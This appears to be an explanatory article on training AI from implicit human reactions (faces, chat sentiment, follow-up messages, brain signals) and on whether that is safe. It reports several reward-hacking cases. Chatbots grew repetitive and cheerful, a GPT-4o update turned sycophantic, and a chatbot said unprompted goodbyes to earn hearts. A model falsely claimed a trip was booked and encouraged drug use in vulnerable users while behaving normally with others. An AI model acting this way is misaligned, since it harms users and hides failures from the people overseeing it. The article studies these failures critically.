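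The team also ran live sessions with ten new observers. The taxi program considered every possible ranking of the three objects, used the observer's face to update its estimate of which was right, and drove accordingly. It scored better than a random driver in nine sessions. In seven, it ended up favouring a ranking that put passengers first, which led to the best driving. Two of the six possible rankings did this, so guessing would have picked one of them about a third of the time. However, each session was a single short episode, and Cui and colleagues called this evaluation preliminary.

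In a final test, 14 of the original observers watched a robot arm sort objects for recycling. The researchers averaged the network's scores across observers and used them to rank eight of the robot's runs. The ranking correlated with the true one at τ = 0.70 (p = 0.034), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This suggests that some of what the network had learned about faces carried over to another task, at least for people whose faces it had been trained on.

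The sketching model and the robot tutor had arguably already learned from people without asking them to teach or react, although Cui and colleagues believed their own system was the first to do so. Their test against a known reward was new, but it took place in favourable conditions, because the observers had money at stake and nothing else to look at. Someone at home might be reacting to something else, such as the news.

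### From faces to text

Jaques next used typed conversation instead of facial expressions. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 exchanges with users. They calculated rewards from signs of enjoyment in the text, including positive sentiment, conversation length and laughter, which they measured by counting "ha"s. They then trained new chatbots on the stored exchanges so that they could test the chatbots before the public used them.

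A chatbot that pursues such a reward without limits soon stops making sense. One learned to ask a question in every turn and to use as many words as possible, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" To prevent this, the researchers used KL-control, which penalises a chatbot for straying from the language model it started as. For each word w, training maximises

$$\frac{r}{c} + \log p(w) - \log \pi(w)$$

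where r is the reward, c sets how much the reward counts, p(w) is the probability that the original model gives the word, and π(w) is the probability that the new chatbot gives it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chatbot gives "great" a probability of 0.4 where the original gave it 0.1. The penalty is log 4, or about 1.4. If the original had given the word only 0.001, the penalty would be about 6. The chatbot can therefore favour cheerful words that already fit the sentence, but it pays heavily for nonsense.

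Users could also vote each reply up or down, which made it possible to compare with explicit feedback, as the sketching experiment had not done. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with 46,061 exchanges in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*. In both studies, paid participants chatted with the bots and rated them on five 7-point scales, including quality and empathy. The table gives the total ratings for chatbots trained on a single signal.

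| Training signal | 2019 study | 2020 study |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment from the user | 15.40 ± 1.49 | 14.40 ± 2.25 |
| Laughter from the user | 12.98 ± 1.60 | 14.28 ± 1.96 |
| Up and down votes | 13.00 ± 1.65 | 14.53 ± 1.96 |

Sentiment worked better than votes as a training signal in the 2019 study, but the advantage disappeared in 2020. Both times, Jaques and colleagues concluded that implicit signals were more scalable, because users voted too rarely to provide enough training data. The shortage of votes is a good reason to use implicit signals, but it does not show that a happy reply is as informative as a vote. The researchers also used votes to choose the implicit signals in the 2020 study, starting with 30 possible rewards and keeping those that were higher for replies with upvotes.

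In the 2020 study, participants gave the language model that the chatbots had started from a total rating of 16.03, compared with 12.18 for the best chatbot trained on a combination of rewards and 11.30 for the chatbot that drew the most positive reactions from users. Viewers' facial expressions and stated preferences had agreed in the sketch experiment, but here reactions improved while ratings fell. The 2019 study had also found no gain in rated quality over the original model, and Jaques and colleagues wrote then that their rewards were "not a perfect proxy for human judgments of quality".

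Repetition was a large part of the problem. In a 2023 interview on Talk RL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, Jaques said that the chatbot had settled into a narrow set of behaviours and become "overly positive, polite and cheerful". She thought that the small amount of data might be the cause. She still favoured implicit signals, such as a user rephrasing a request until the answer is right and then stopping, because they cost nothing extra to collect.

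### Research in 2025 and 2026

In the mainstream method, companies such as OpenAI instead pay people to compare outputs, then train a reward model to predict their choices, much as Christiano and colleagues did with video clips. In the same interview, Jaques acknowledged that this approach has an advantage because a reward model can score any number of new outputs, whereas the 2019 chatbots learned only from replies that someone had received. OpenAI's method also includes the KL penalty.

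Recent work on implicit feedback makes more use of what people say than of how cheerful they sound. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on 14,000 real conversations using the messages that users sent after getting an answer. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. The researchers show the model that complaint and calculate how much it would change the probability of each word in the original answer:

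$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here yᵢ is a word in the answer, y₍<i₎ stands for the words before it, x is the conversation up to that point and o is the user's next message. If the complaint makes a word less likely, A is negative and training discourages that word. In this example, training would discourage the unnecessary words but not the "yes", whereas a frown would have shown only that something was wrong.

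The gains were modest. Qwen3-8B, an open model, rose from 83.9% to 85.0% on an instruction-following test and from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with another model's. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on a set of hard problems. These benchmarks were automated, so they don't show whether users would notice a difference.

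Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, were less optimistic. They asked a stronger model to rewrite answers that users had complained about, and trained smaller models on the results. With one set of conversations, a model called Vicuna scored 6.86 on short questions when the rewrites took account of the complaint, up from 6.38 when the answers were rewritten from scratch. On longer, more complex questions, using the complaint lowered the score from 27.97 to 23.38. Praise tended to come after slightly more toxic requests, because some users praised the chatbot for going along with things it should have refused.

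Other researchers have looked for reactions that people do not have to express. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used brain signals as the reward for a simulated robot arm that had to carry objects around obstacles. The arm performed significantly better than one trained on a sparse reward and about as well as one trained on a frequent, detailed reward. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), an assistant learns to predict how a user would reply to a draft before showing it, much as the LC-GAN's discriminator predicted viewers' reactions to drawings. The user sees only the final draft, so a simulated user supplies the replies to the other drafts.

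### Would learning from reactions make AI safer?

The case for the safety claim is that nobody can write down everything people care about. A cleaning robot whose only goal is a clean floor would not be designed to avoid waking a baby, but its owner's wince would reveal the mistake at once. Reactions can reveal problems the designers never thought of, and people keep reacting after the product is released. The complaint about the yes-or-no question is a small example of such a reaction, and the taxi experiment shows that faces carry some of the same information.

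The argument against the safety claim predates the sketching paper. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and using that happiness to reinforce the behaviour of more intelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, objected that such a machine might end up filling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that molecular smileys would not fool it. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) quoted this reply as an example of the deeper mistake of assuming that a machine would sort unfamiliar cases into the same categories as people do.

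Hibbard's reply addresses a machine that mistakes something else for a human smile, but not one that recognises smiles perfectly and produces them by means that do people no good, such as a drug or a comforting lie. More accurate recognition could make this worse, because the machine would pursue real smiles more effectively. Yudkowsky's scenario requires a machine far more powerful than any in these experiments. The LC-GAN could only choose 128 numbers for a drawing, so it was harmless whatever its reward. But a machine does not have to be superintelligent to improve people's reactions without doing them good. The 2020 chatbots showed a mild version of this when they drew happier replies but got lower ratings.

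Systems trained on explicit feedback have had worse failures. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it within days. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

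In a more controlled test at Meta, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a chatbot to earn the heart emojis that users can attach to its messages. The paper called these hearts implicit feedback, but they are explicit in the sense used here because tapping one is a deliberate judgement. The most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts, although hearts remained rare, at about 0.13% of messages. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the chatbot began saying goodbye for no reason. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

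In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to tell users that their trip was booked when its booking tool had failed. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage habits such as drug use in users who would rate such replies highly. This happened even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, and the model behaved normally with the rest, which would make the problem hard to detect.

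All three systems learned from explicit ratings, so they are evidence about smiles and tones of voice only by analogy. The analogy is close in the booking case, because a user who believes the trip is booked will smile as readily as they will give a good rating, and neither reaction can reflect a failure they don't know about. One advantage of facial expressions is that a camera can record everyone, not just the few who tap a heart. But an expression also comes faster than a rating, which leaves less time for second thoughts.

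### Possible safeguards

KL-control is the most common defence. It kept the 2019 and 2020 chatbots intelligible, but it did not stop them becoming repetitive and too cheerful, and Meta's chatbot learned its goodbyes despite a similar penalty. The penalty limits how far a system can move from its original behaviour, whether or not the change is an improvement. A system can learn to flatter without moving far, because flattery is ordinary language.

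Comparing the proxy with people's considered judgement is more informative. The preference test did this for the sketches, and the ratings did it for the chatbots, revealing a problem that was not apparent from the reactions. Such a check is useful only if someone acts on the result. OpenAI knew of its testers' doubts before the release, and has since promised to let such concerns block a launch even when user trials look good. Automated checks are weaker. Williams and colleagues used other language models to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, which helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. Ordinary safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

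The taxi experiment suggests a third approach. Its program used faces as evidence about which objects were valuable and then pursued those objects, so making the observer smile in some other way would not have improved its results. The LC-GAN and the chatbots learned to elicit the reactions themselves. Treating reactions as evidence partly answers Yudkowsky's objection, but it was easy in the taxi experiment because there were only six possible rankings and one of them was correct, whereas nobody has a comparable list of everything people might want from a home assistant.

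### Consent and persuasion

A system that reads reactions accurately could still be used against the people it records. Cui and colleagues warned that someone could record people's responses to advertisements or political messages without their consent, infer their beliefs on sensitive subjects and use the results to make the messages more persuasive. Implicit feedback is easy to collect because people give it without being asked, and this also makes such misuse easier. Someone who declines to rate a message can't easily keep their face from reacting to it.

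Cui and colleagues also warned that a system might misread people from groups that were poorly represented in its training data. And people who know that a machine is learning from their faces could fake their reactions to control it, which might be dangerous if the machine were a robot moving through a busy hospital. Liu and colleagues pointed out that training on users' conversations could leak private information, and they asked others to use their method only for research.
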